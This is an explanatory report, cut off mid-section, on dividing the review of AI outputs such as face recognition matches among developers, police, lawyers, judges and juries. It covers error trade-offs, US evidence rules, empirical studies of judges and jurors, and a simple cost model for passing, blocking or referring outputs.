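# Dividing the review of AI outputs among checkers with different competences and incentives

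## Why divide the review of AI outputs among several checkers?

An AI output, such as a face match or a draft legal brief, usually passes one or more checkers before anyone relies on it. A checker is a person, organisation or program that examines an AI output and can stop it, pass it, refer it to someone else or object to it. A stage is a point in the sequence at which a checker decides what happens to the output. Dividing review among different checkers is much older than AI. Trial courts have long split the testing of evidence among opposing parties, a judge and a jury, who know different things and have different reasons to care about the answer.

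### One face match and six checkers

Suppose a prosecutor offers a jury a program's report that the face in a security video is the defendant's. That identification depends on both the program's similarity scores and a person's choice. Police take a still from the video, and the program scores the face against every photograph in a database and returns the best-scoring photographs as candidates. Someone then chooses a candidate or decides that none of them is right. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in the case of Robert Williams, whom police in Michigan wrongly arrested. The search covered 49 million photographs and produced 243 candidates, and the examiner picked the one that the program had ranked ninth.

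At least six checkers could catch a wrong match before a verdict. They differ in competence (whether they can spot a defect), access (whether they can see the data and the system) and incentive (whether they gain by finding the defect). At trial, two of them are known as the proponent (the prosecutor, who offers the evidence) and the opponent (the defendant, against whom the prosecutor offers it).

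| Checker | Competence | Access | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows how the program works and tends to fail | Has the code and test results, rarely the case file | A defect found early improves the product; a public one costs sales |
| Police operator | Can compare faces, with or without training | Has the video, the candidates and the scores | Wants leads, and a rejected match may leave none |
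| Prosecutor | Knows the case, seldom the software | Has the police file and can question the police | Wants to win, but has a duty to disclose evidence that helps the defence |
| Defence | Needs to hire an expert on the software | Knows where the defendant was; often cannot examine the system | Gains a great deal by exposing a false match |
| Judge | Expert in law, rarely in software | Depends mostly on what the parties bring | No stake in the result |
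| Jury | Ordinary judgment of faces and witnesses | Sees only what the judge admits | No stake in the result |

The basic case for dividing the work is that no checker in the table is strong in every column. For example, the developer knows most about how the program fails but has little reason to disclose it, while the defence has every reason to look for failures but often cannot inspect the program.

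Competence is the easiest of the three to measure, and the results are discouraging. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) reports that police guidelines call the human examiner's review of the candidates "arguably the most important" step, yet there is little research on how accurately people match low-resolution faces. People make mistakes even with sharp pictures. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) gave 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of faces each. Nine pairs showed two different people whom a commercial program had scored as very similar, and three showed the same person twice. The volunteers accepted between 8.5% and 21% of the program's false matches, depending on how strict a setting the false match had cleared, and rejected a third of the true ones. Trained examiners would probably do better, but the volunteers saw clear, passport-style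 photographs and did not know the program's conclusion, which a police operator often does.

Competent checkers also need to understand what kind of information they are reviewing. In Britain, according to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, a specially trained operator assesses the candidate matches and passes a confirmed match to an investigating officer, who reviews it along with the other evidence. Police there run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the national database. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence requiring further enquiries, not evidence (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026, citing the Guardian). An officer who mistakes a match for evidence is unlikely to add much as a second checker.

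Checkers may need access to both the AI system and the facts of the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the evidence rules of the US federal courts, worries that an AI program may be unreliable in ways that nobody in court can detect. Its example is a face recognition witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Lawyers can cross-examine that witness but not the program. The committee therefore suggests, in a draft note to judges, asking whether the opposing party and independent evaluators can access the system, for instance through research licences.

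The defendant may be the person best placed to check the facts of the case, even without any knowledge of the software. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. According to his complaint, the department's policy treats a match only as a lead. A checker can also lack evidence because another checker withholds it. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) presents Robert Dillon's account. He alleges in a lawsuit that police used a wrong match to obtain a warrant for his arrest while concealing evidence that he could not have committed the crime. If he is right, whoever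 approved the warrant reviewed an incomplete file.

A checker's incentive determines whether it uses the competence and access it has. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say that to oversee an AI system effectively, a person needs causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control (including the ability to stay attentive through a dull job) and fitting intentions. Epistemic access covers both competence and access as the table uses those words. Fitting intentions are close to incentive, though a conscientious operator may look hard for errors without gaining anything by it.

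On this account, one person must meet all four conditions. A trial relies on people who each lack at least one. The defence has a motive to attack the match but cannot exclude it, while the judge can exclude it but has no particular reason to be suspicious. The case for dividing review therefore rests on the claim that a group can meet conditions that no member meets alone. This is plausible, but it depends on how the members are connected. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a later paper that adopts the four conditions, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. It suggests that more motivating work may help, whereas courts set one interested party against another.

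### False passes and false blocks

A checker can let a defective output through (a false pass) or stop a sound one (a false block). In the face search, a false pass puts an innocent person under suspicion, while a false block means the police miss a culprit whose photograph they already had. How much each error matters depends on the use. *A Tale of Two Errors*, by a fingerprint researcher at the US standards institute NIST, contrasts a police search of fingerprints from a crime scene with unlocking a phone, where a false block only means that the user has to type a password.

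An organisation can adjust how strict most stages are by changing the threshold, which is how probable a defect must be before the stage stops the output. A lower threshold makes a stage stricter. Makers of face recognition programs instead define the threshold as the similarity score that a candidate must reach, so raising it makes the stage stricter.

Lowering the score a face-matching program requires for a match finds more of the people who are in a database, but it also produces more false matches. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, reports tests of the program behind the Police National Database on about 180,000 photographs. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. With the required score at 0.90, the program found 91.9% of the people who were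 there and never put forward a wrong candidate for someone who was absent. At 0.80, it found 99.0%, but 2.7% of the searches for absent people returned somebody else. Lowering the score to 0.70 raised the share of people found by only 0.8 percentage points, to 99.8%, while the share of false matches rose by about 30 points, to 32.6%.

Moving the threshold to reduce one error usually increases the other, because some strangers resemble each other more than two photographs of the same person do. Reducing both at once requires a better checker, through a clearer picture, a better program or more training. Average error rates also hide differences between groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the program put forward a wrong candidate in 9.9% of searches for absent Black women and in almost none for absent white men.

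British police's response to this trade-off shows how incentives can influence decisions. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on police documents, that the National Police Chiefs' Council learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a stricter setting. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

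The two percentages don't show how many good leads the strict setting lost, because they count right and wrong candidates together. In the laboratory's test, even the 0.90 setting kept most true matches, but stills from real crimes are often worse than the test photographs, so the loss was probably larger in practice. The complaints came only from the police, who notice when a search returns no candidates. People whom a lenient setting puts on a candidate list will often never hear of it.

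### The court's words for stages and thresholds

Lawyers distinguish between two questions about evidence that are easy to confuse. The judge decides whether the jury may hear an item of evidence at all (its admissibility), and the jury decides how much the item proves (its weight). Admitting a face match as evidence therefore doesn't mean that the judge endorses it.

Evidence can lack authenticity or reliability. It is authentic if it is what its proponent says it is, and reliable if the process that produced it gives correct results. A printout may be the genuine record of a search that police ran on the robbery video, and the match it reports may still be wrong. Equally, even an excellent program gives a worthless answer if someone has doctored the video. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules makes the same distinction when it warns that a certificate authenticating a computer's output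 does not show that the output is reliable.

A legal standard of proof is also a threshold, set by how strong the proof must be. Criminal trials most often use three standards. The most lenient, sufficiency, requires enough evidence that a reasonable jury could find the fact. The preponderance standard requires that the fact be more likely true than not. A conviction requires the third standard, proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

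The sufficiency and preponderance standards can give opposite results. If a judge thinks the match is probably wrong but accepts that sensible jurors could disagree, the match meets the sufficiency standard and fails the preponderance standard. In US federal courts, the proponent ordinarily has to meet only the sufficiency standard on authenticity, but has to show the reliability of expert evidence by a preponderance. The reasonable doubt standard applies to the verdict as a whole. A jury may therefore hear a match that is only probably right, but should convict only if all the evidence together proves guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

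### Where, how strict, and what happens when checkers rely on one another

Anyone who arranges a sequence of checks has to decide when each one should happen. A jury may not hear about a false face recognition match until the defendant has spent months in jail. Argueta and colleagues quote a 2026 Indiana law that requires an earlier check. Under that law, police who have used face recognition to identify a suspect may not show a witness a lineup unless they also have other evidence against that person.

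How strict to make each check is a separate decision that depends on the neighbouring stages. A lenient search does less harm if a careful examiner comes next. But a strict check can make the next reviewer's task harder, because it stops the easy errors and leaves pairs that are difficult to tell apart. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers did worst on the pairs that had cleared the program's strictest settings, accepting 21% of the false matches. Strictness still reduces errors overall, since the program's false matches fell about a hundredfold between the most lenient and the strictest range, while the reviewers' rate of accepting them rose two and a half times. An organisation that measured its reviewers on easy cases would overestimate how well they do on hard ones.

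When one checker relies on another, the second can repeat the first's mistake. Robert Dillon's arrest is one of more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years linked to face recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. In many of the known cases, a witness had also picked the suspect from a lineup. The witness's choice is a weaker second opinion than it seems, because the program searches for faces that resemble the culprit's, and that resemblance can mislead the witness too. Argueta and colleagues tested this with 104 students, who learned a face and then looked through six photographs. In most of the lineups, the person was missing and the program's best lookalike from a database took their place. Students picked the lookalike in 8% to 9% of lineups when the database held 500 or 5,000 photographs, and in 20% when it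 held 24,000. The experiment used only eight target faces, so the exact rates could easily shift, but the mechanism is hard to dispute, and police databases are far larger.

This report uses courts as a comparison because they have long experience with all three problems. But trials also exist to protect rights and to reach verdicts that the public will accept as legitimate, so the report does not treat them as a model to copy. For example, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended in 2026 that judges admit fewer past convictions as evidence against the credibility of defendants who testify, partly so that fear of exposure does not keep defendants from exercising their right to testify. A hospital that used the court's sequence of checks for its scans would not need that rule.

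## How does a trial divide screening among the parties, the judge and the jury?

If the prosecutor's face match reaches trial in a US federal court, the defence can object to it, the judge can exclude it, and the jurors can decide not to believe it. These checks depend on one another. The judge rarely acts until a party objects, the jury sees only what the judge admits, and an appeal court mostly reviews mistakes that a party objected to at the time. Most cases never reach trial, since well over nine in ten federal convictions come from guilty pleas.

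### From disclosure to appeal

The defence has to know about the match before it can object. If the defence asks, the prosecutor must hand over the results of scientific tests it plans to use and a statement of what its experts will say. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the prosecutor must also disclose important evidence that favours the defendant, whether or not anyone asks. A list showing that the program scored other people higher might well qualify. But the prosecutor first decides what qualifies, so a party who wants to win controls much of what the opponent gets to check. The duty to explain an opinion and its basis covers only expert witnesses, so if the witness is an officer who just ran the search, the defence may learn much less about the program.

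Under Rule 103 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can challenge the admission of evidence on appeal only if it objected in time and gave the specific reason, unless the reason was obvious. (A party challenging the exclusion of evidence must have told the judge what the evidence would have shown.) A lawyer who objects only that the match is irrelevant has not preserved the argument that the program is unreliable. If nobody objected, the appeal court can still correct a "plain error", but defendants rarely win that way because they must show that the mistake was obvious, affected the result and seriously damaged the fairness or reputation of the proceedings. The process therefore relies on the opposing party to point out problems. If the defence lawyer does not know that a program makes more false matches for Black women, nobody later in the process is likely to ask about it.

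The judge usually rules without the jury present and can admit the match, exclude it, admit part of it, or admit it on condition that the prosecutor supplies missing proof later. The judge may read studies and sworn statements that the jury could not properly hear, because the only evidence rules that apply at this point are those on privilege, which protect communications such as a client's confidences to a lawyer.

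The parties can still argue about the match after the judge admits it. At the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' meeting in May 2026, its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, gave the example of confessions. The judge decides whether police coerced the confession, and a defendant who loses that argument may make it again to the jury. The prosecutor therefore has to persuade both the judge and the jury, while the defence needs to persuade only one of them.

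Cross-examination comes next, but the defence can use it only on human witnesses. If Robert Williams had gone to trial, his lawyer could have asked the examiner why they passed over eight candidates whom the program ranked higher. To challenge the program itself, the defence has only substitutes for cross-examination, such as test data, its own expert or proof that the program has produced contradictory outputs. These all cost money, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules still regards the lack of cross-examination as a concern.

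When a face match combines the work of a person and a machine, the law protects cross-examination of the person better than scrutiny of the machine. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a laboratory analyst tested suspected drugs and then left her job. Prosecutors called a colleague who had taken no part in the tests. He went through her notes on the stand and gave what he called an independent opinion. The Supreme Court held that her statements supported his opinion only if they were true, so the jury was hearing them as evidence of the facts she reported. If she had made them for use in a prosecution, the defendant had a right to cross-examine her.

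A police force, then, probably can't send a colleague to relay what an absent face examiner concluded. Lower courts are split on whether the colleague may rely on the examiner's report without reading it out, according to a survey for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, and most apparently don't allow it. Courts have generally not applied the right of confrontation to raw machine output, because it is not a person's statement.

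After the parties finish presenting evidence, the judge instructs the jurors on the law and can warn them about particular pieces of evidence. The committee has drafted a warning about AI evidence for judges to consider. In its December 2025 draft, the committee advised jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable, or unreliable, simply because a machine produced it. By May 2026 it had removed the words "or unreliable", leaving only a warning against trusting the machine too much.

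The jury's verdict must be unanimous, and the jury gives no reasons for it. Rule 606(b) bars jurors from testifying afterwards about their deliberations, with narrow exceptions. In 2017 the Supreme Court added an exception for a juror's clear statement that racial bias motivated a vote to convict. If all twelve jurors misunderstand the program's error rate, a later checker is unlikely to find out.

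A convicted defendant can appeal. The appeal court then asks whether the trial judge's decision to let the jury hear the match was within the range of reasonable choices, rather than making that decision afresh. If it was not, the court asks whether the mistake mattered. Prosecutors can often appeal before trial against a ruling that excludes evidence, but they can't appeal against an acquittal, so a jury's false block is permanent.

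Some mistakes by trial judges also never reach an appeal court. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules found that many trial judges had misapplied the rule on using past convictions to discredit a defendant who testifies. Appeal courts seldom corrected these errors, because under *Luce v. United States* (1984) defendants can challenge such a ruling only if they testify, and many choose not to once the judge has allowed their convictions to be used.

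### The judge's two thresholds

Whether the jury may hear an item of evidence often depends on another fact, which lawyers call a preliminary fact. The judge handles preliminary facts in two quite different ways.

Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides the fact. The rule doesn't state how sure the judge has to be, but the Supreme Court set the standard in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). Prosecutors wanted to use one alleged drug conspirator's statement against another. They could do so only if the conspiracy existed, and the Court held that the judge had to find by a preponderance of the evidence that it did.

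When the relevance of evidence depends on another fact, the judge decides under Rule 104(b) only whether a jury could find that fact. The leading case is *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), about a man accused of selling videotapes that he knew were stolen. Prosecutors wanted to show that he had earlier sold suspiciously cheap televisions, which would suggest guilty knowledge only if the televisions were stolen too. The Court held that the trial judge should look at all the evidence and ask whether a jury could reasonably find it more likely than not that the televisions were stolen. The judge should not weigh the credibility of witnesses or decide whether the televisions were in fact stolen.

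Two objections to the face match show the difference. Suppose the defence argues that the still came from a different shop's camera, but the manager of the robbed shop swears that it came from his. Even a judge who thinks the manager is probably mistaken must leave the question to the jury, because reasonable jurors could believe him. Suppose instead the defence argues that nobody has shown that the program works on pictures this blurred. A judge who thinks it probably doesn't work on them must exclude the expert's testimony, even if reasonable jurors could disagree.

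Judges sometimes confuse their own role with the jury's. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) describes *United States v. Evans* (2013), in which a trial judge excluded a defendant's birth certificate after deciding that the government's witnesses against it were credible. The appeal court held that this was a mistake, because a juror could have accepted an official state document as genuine.

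The main rules that apply to a face match fit on this map as follows.

| Question about the match | Rule | What the judge has to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Does it make guilt more or less probable? | 401, with 104(b) in practice | A reasonable jury could think so |
| Is the still really from the robbery video, and the printout from this search? | 901(a) | A reasonable jury could find that it is |
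| If an expert presents it, are the methods reliable, and did the expert apply them reliably here? | 702, with 104(a) | More likely than not |
| Could it mislead the jurors or prejudice them unfairly? | 403 | Exclude only if such dangers substantially outweigh its value |

Rule 403 differs from the others because the judge weighs the evidence's value against its risks, such as misleading the jury, instead of finding a fact. The judge can exclude the evidence only if the risks "substantially" outweigh its value, so the rule favours letting the jury hear it. A judge might use the rule if a witness planned to announce a "99% match", since jurors could easily mistake a similarity score for a 99% chance that the defendant is the robber. The judge could exclude the number but still let the witness report the match.

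The threshold sometimes depends on which rule a lawyer invokes. Suppose prosecutors have a recorded confession and the defendant says the voice is someone else's. In *United States v. Gil* (1995), one federal appeal court treated a dispute of this kind as a question of authenticity and left it to the jury. In *United States v. Brinson* (2014), another required the judge to find it more likely than not that the defendant had made the statements, because the hearsay rule that admits a party's own statements applies only if the party made them. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, thinks the stricter approach in *Brinson* is right.

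The same problem arises with machine output. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a computer's output with evidence that the process "produces an accurate result", and the evidence need only satisfy a reasonable jury. The easier standard therefore seems to apply to a question of reliability. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules calls the provision an odd fit for an authenticity rule. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply the tests of Rule 702 to AI output that no expert presents, though Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are slowly moving towards shelving the AI project.

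### How reliability became a question of weight

For much of the twentieth century, many US courts admitted scientific evidence if specialists in the field generally accepted the method. The Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit by two families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Court held that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the trial judge to check that scientific testimony is relevant and reliable.

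The Court suggested that judges consider whether a theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists accept it. For a face match, the error rate would matter a great deal, and a judge would want one measured on pictures like the still in the case. The list is flexible. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's duty to experts whose knowledge is technical or comes from experience, which would include a face examiner.

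*Daubert* said little about how sure the judge has to be. In a committee report reproduced by Open Casebook, the rule-makers complained that the decision mentioned the preponderance standard only in a footnote, amid a long discussion of how liberal the evidence rules are. Rule 104(a) did not state the standard either. Many courts then held that objections to an expert's data, or to how the expert applied a method, were matters of weight for the jury. A participant in *Conference on Proposed Amendments* (2019), a discussion published in the *Fordham Law Review*, summed up the result as "all challenges go off to the jury".

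Calling an objection a matter of weight lowers the threshold for admitting evidence, though it can sound like judicial restraint. A judge who takes this view of the blurred image never decides whether the program probably works on such pictures, and the jury may hear a match that the rules were meant to keep out. In the Federalist Society's *Admitting Expert Evidence Under Rule 702*, a speaker describes several rulings that, in different ways, let juries hear unsupported or otherwise unreliable testimony.

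The 2023 amendment wrote the threshold into Rule 702. The proponent now has to show the court that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Formally, the standard had been the same since 1993. Once the judge makes that finding, the jury decides how much weight to give the testimony. If an expert has an adequate basis but has not read every relevant study, for example, the other side can point this out to the jury.

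### The 2026 proposal to rewrite Rule 104

The Judicial Conference's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) would add a sentence to Rule 104(a) requiring the proponent to establish a preliminary fact by a preponderance, unless another rule provides otherwise. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 stated the same standard for experts. Capra argues that a good lawyer can find *Bourjaily*, but rules should also work for lawyers who arrive unprepared. Capra adds that, now that Rule 702 states the standard, someone might argue that it doesn't apply to rules that leave it out.

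The proposal for Rule 104(b) is more ambitious, because it would abolish the concept of conditional relevance. The present rule applies when "the relevance of evidence depends on whether a fact exists". Berman (2026), in *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead*, quotes the examples the original drafters gave in 1972. A spoken warning proves that someone had notice only if that person heard it, and a letter counts as a person's admission only if that person wrote or authorised it. The drafters contrasted these with evidence that is relevant in the ordinary way, such as proof that a murder defendant bought the right kind of weapon the day before the killing.

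Ronald Allen, a law professor at Northwestern University, has argued since 1992 that all evidence depends on some further premise, so there is no such contrast. The only difference is whether a witness supplies the premise or jurors already know it. He told the committee about a prison fight in which the defendant claimed self-defence and wanted to prove that the guards had put on leather gloves before coming to his cell. The prison was the town's main employer, and everyone there knew that guards who put on gloves were expecting a fight. A jury in Chicago would need a witness to explain what the gloves meant.

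If Allen is right, a rule for "conditional" relevance covers either everything or nothing. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also points out that the present text seems to put ordinary relevance under Rule 104(a), which has a higher standard, so relevance would be harder to prove in straightforward cases than in conditional ones. Most courts avoid this by asking in every case what a reasonable juror could find. The new Rule 104(b) would make that the official test for all relevance, and would let the judge consider "common knowledge and experience" as well as proof.

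Capra's memo collects cases in which courts or parties went wrong under the old wording. In *United States v. Paycer* (2025), for instance, a defendant argued that jurors had to agree unanimously that he had committed an earlier bad act before any of them could consider it. The appeal court rejected this, partly because a "savvy lawyer" could turn almost any relevance question into a conditional one and demand a separate vote on each. Since the defendant lost, the case is an example of wasted argument more than of a wrong result.

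One committee member said she had never seen a problem in her years of litigating and presiding over trials. The Justice Department's representative said its lawyers cope with the present rule, and worried that the new split between two standards might also confuse people. The committee still voted for both changes without opposition. It took them together because a preponderance standard added to Rule 104(a) alone might seem to cover ordinary relevance.

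The changes would probably alter few rulings on face matches, because Rules 702 and 901(a) would keep their current thresholds. The case for amending Rule 104(a) is the stronger of the two, because judges may misapply a standard that the text leaves out, as they did with Rule 702.

The proposal is open for public comment from 14 August 2026 to 15 February 2027 (U.S. Courts, 2026). The committee has set a hearing for 11 January, if anyone asks to testify by 8 December. Several more bodies, including the Supreme Court, must then approve the proposal, and it could take effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest. State courts have their own rules, and Berman notes that Maryland's version also includes conditional relevance.

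### Why not let one checker decide everything?

The committee explains the two thresholds by the relative competence of judges and juries. Capra told the May meeting that judges are no better than juries at deciding what is relevant, but are better at deciding questions such as whether an expert's testimony is reliable. According to the draft note to the new rule, a lower standard suits questions on which the jury is as well placed as the judge and also runs little risk of being misled.

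That second condition matters because jurors may not ignore evidence they have reason to doubt. If they decide that the still came from another shop, they will ignore the match without being told to, so the judge risks little by leaving the question to them. But jurors who suspect that a confession was coerced may believe it anyway. Unreliable expert evidence is more like the confession, because jurors may be unable to tell how far to discount it. They may also assume that a judge would not have let them hear a bad test.

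Others justify the division by the jury's right to decide. The Constitution guarantees a jury in serious criminal cases, and a judge who excluded every witness he or she disbelieved would in effect be trying the case. This right explains why judges may not weigh credibility under Rule 104(b), and why a judge can acquit a defendant when no reasonable jury could convict but can never order a jury to convict. No experiment on competence could refute this argument, since people can have a right to make decisions that someone else would make better.

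Efficiency is a more modest reason. Under Rule 102 (as published by Justia), courts should avoid unjustifiable expense and delay as well as find the truth. An early ruling can prevent days of testimony about a worthless test. But hearings take time too, and Allen told the committee that he had seen law firms in complex cases put a tremendous amount of effort into conditional relevance, so it makes sense to reserve the judge's full attention for questions the jury would struggle with.

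Screening may also improve the evidence that the parties bring. They choose the experts, and if no judge screened their choices, they could pick the most persuasive expert over the most careful. A prosecutor who expects a judge to ask for an error rate has a reason to get one before trial. A 2001 RAND study by Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill found some support for this in 399 federal court opinions on expert evidence in civil cases from 1980 to 1999. After *Daubert*, judges found a growing share of the challenged evidence unreliable until about 1997, when the share began to fall. The fall could mean that parties had started to bring better evidence or had stopped bringing the worst, but it could also mean that judges had become less strict. The study is also limited because written opinions cover only a fraction of rulings.

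The oldest reason for screening evidence before jurors see it is that they are supposedly too easily impressed. Judges seem to believe this, since several appeal courts have said that *Daubert* screening matters less when a judge tries the case alone. But judges can also be influenced by information they are supposed to disregard. In experiments that Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski published in 2005, more than 200 judges decided hypothetical cases, some after seeing such information. Several kinds of it, including a past conviction and a privileged conversation, still influenced their decisions. Splitting the work would therefore be useful even if judges and jurors were equally clever, because the judge can inspect doubtful evidence and keep it from the jurors who decide the case.

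### What judges and jurors understand about expert evidence

Surveys have cast doubt on the claim that judges are better at assessing reliability. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001) questioned 400 state trial judges across the United States about the *Daubert* factors. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but when asked how they would apply the factors, only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability (whether a test could prove a theory wrong) and only 4% did so for error rates. They did far better on peer review and general acceptance, which largely concern what other people think of the science.

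These figures are 25 years old, come from state rather than federal judges, and depend on how the researchers coded short answers. A judge in a real case also has briefs and experts from both sides. Even so, almost no judge could explain error rate, which may be the most important factor on the list for a face match.

In an experiment, Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) gave 144 Florida judges a summary of a sexual harassment case in which a psychologist wanted to testify about a study. Some judges read about a sound study, and others about one that lacked a control group or had another serious flaw. The flaws did not reliably affect whether the judges would admit the testimony, and neither did publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

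Jurors have done slightly better on a similar task, though not well. McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriel Nuñez (2009) gave 248 people eligible for jury service a case summary that included an expert's study, again either sound or flawed. Participants rated the study lower when it had no control group, but did not notice when something other than the supposed cause could explain the result, or when the experimenter's expectations could have biased it. None of the flaws changed their verdicts. Both experiments used written summaries without an opposing expert or cross-examination, so they show how people assess expert evidence when the other side does not challenge it, a condition that is less artificial for poorer defendants.

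Jurors can use error rates when someone states them plainly. In an online study by Brandon Garrett, William Crozier and Rebecca Grady (2020), 897 people read testimony that matched a suspect by fingerprint or by a newer method of comparing voices. They were much more likely to convict on fingerprint evidence. Telling them how often examiners make mistakes reduced guilty votes in the fingerprint cases but had no clear effect in the voice cases, perhaps because people already doubted that method. Most people probably know face recognition from unlocking their phones, so they may treat it more like fingerprints. If so, stating its error rate plainly could matter a good deal.

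There is less research on how jurors weigh an algorithm's conclusion. Rachel Rogers and Susan VanderPlas (2024) had people read testimony about whether a bullet came from a particular gun, with or without an algorithm's comparison to support the examiner. Readers rated reliability and credibility so close to the top of the scale in every version that the researchers could learn little about the algorithm's own effect. The result is still some reason to worry about face matches, because jurors may start out believing nearly all forensic evidence.

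Juries look better in research on real trials. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided the case. Judge and jury agreed about 78% of the time. When they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient, and they did not disagree more often in cases that the judge considered difficult. If jurors were simply failing to follow difficult evidence, one would expect more disagreement in those cases. But agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were accurate, because the judge and jury had heard the same witnesses, and a convincing false match would probably have fooled both.

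The studies give little reason to think judges understand science much better than jurors do. A judge's advantages come mostly from the job. The judge can order the prosecutor to produce test results, take a week to read them, hear from experts before anyone has told the jury about the match, and learn from the last such case. The judge's decision is also open to criticism in a way the jury's is not, because the parties can usually see the judge's reasons and an appeal court can reject them. Most of these advantages disappear if the defence raises no objection or can't afford an expert. The judge then knows about as much about the program as the jurors do, and nobody has given the judge a reason to doubt it.

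## How strict should each stage be?

A checker who is unsure whether an output is sound has to decide how much doubt is too much. That threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on whether anyone else will review the output afterwards. A checker who makes the final decision may therefore need a quite different threshold from one whose decision a colleague or jury will review. A few lines of algebra give the threshold in each case.

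### The last checker

Suppose a police supervisor is the last person to review a face match before an arrest, and thinks there is a probability q that the match is wrong. Let H be the harm of a false pass (police arrest an innocent person) and B the cost of a false block (police drop a correct lead). Passing the match has an expected cost of qH, the chance that it is wrong times the harm if it is. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − q)B. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

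q > B / (B + H).

Only the ratio of H to B matters, so any unit will do. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the supervisor should block matches that are more likely wrong than right. If a false pass is nine times as bad as a false block, say H = 90 and B = 10, the threshold drops to a 10% chance of error, so the supervisor should block even a match that is 85% likely to be correct. A reader who finds that too strict probably thinks a wrongful arrest is less than nine times as bad as a lost lead.

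### Passing, blocking or referring

An earlier checker can often do a third thing, which is to refer the output to someone else. Let k be the cost of a referral, including the delay. The next checker isn't perfect either: call the share of defects that this person misses m, and the share of sound outputs that this person blocks f. The expected cost of referring is then

k + qmH + (1 − q)fB.

Referring beats passing when this is less than qH, which happens when

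q > (k + fB) / (H(1 − m) + fB).

It beats blocking when it is less than (1 − q)B, which happens when

q < (B(1 − f) − k) / (B(1 − f) + mH).

If H and B stay at 90 and 10, a referral costs 1, and the next checker misses 20% of defects and blocks 10% of sound outputs, then the early checker should refer any output with a probability of defect between 2.7% and 29.6%. Referral has the lowest expected cost in that range, as the costs at four points show.

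| Probability of a defect | Cost of passing | Cost of blocking | Cost of referring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 | 9.8 | 2.3 | Pass |
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 2.9 | Refer |
| 20% | 18.0 | 8.0 | 5.4 | Refer |
| 40% | 36.0 | 6.0 | 8.8 | Block |

This early checker is less willing than the last checker to either approve or block an output. The last checker would approve an output with a 5% chance of a defect and block one with a 20% chance, while the early checker would send both on for further review.

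All of this depends on the next checker being good. If that person misses 80% of defects instead of 20%, the lower limit (10.5%) exceeds the upper (9.9%), so nothing is worth referring. The early checker should then block at 10%, as if nobody came next.

There is a quick way to see whether a second checker is worth having at all. A referral helps most when q is exactly at the last checker's threshold, where passing and blocking cost the same amount, BH/(B + H), or 9 in the example. Referring at that point leaves a fraction m + f of that cost in place and removes the rest, so no referral is worthwhile unless

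k < (1 − m − f) × BH / (B + H).

In the example, a referral to the better checker is worth up to 6.3. A referral to the one who misses 80% is worth at most 0.9, which is less than its cost of 1.

Decision analysts call this a value-of-information problem, in which more information is worth gathering only if it might change the decision. In *Multistage Adjudication*, an article on how courts and agencies should decide which cases to continue, Kaplow (2013) describes the same comparison in words for licences, drug approvals and mergers. Investigating a merger that an official would otherwise allow is worthwhile if the expected gain from stopping harmful mergers exceeds the expected loss from mistakenly stopping harmless ones plus the cost of the investigation.

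The formulas treat m and f as fixed, but they rarely are. The volunteers Edakoth and colleagues tested, for example, did much worse on hard pairs of faces than on easy ones. At their error rates, and with the same H, B and k as before, reviewers should see matches that have a 5% to 40% chance of being wrong if the pairs are easy, but only those with a 6% to 22% chance if the pairs are hard. The early checker should therefore refer a match with a 30% chance of being wrong if the pair is easy, but block it if the pair is hard.

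### When the only choices are to block or send on

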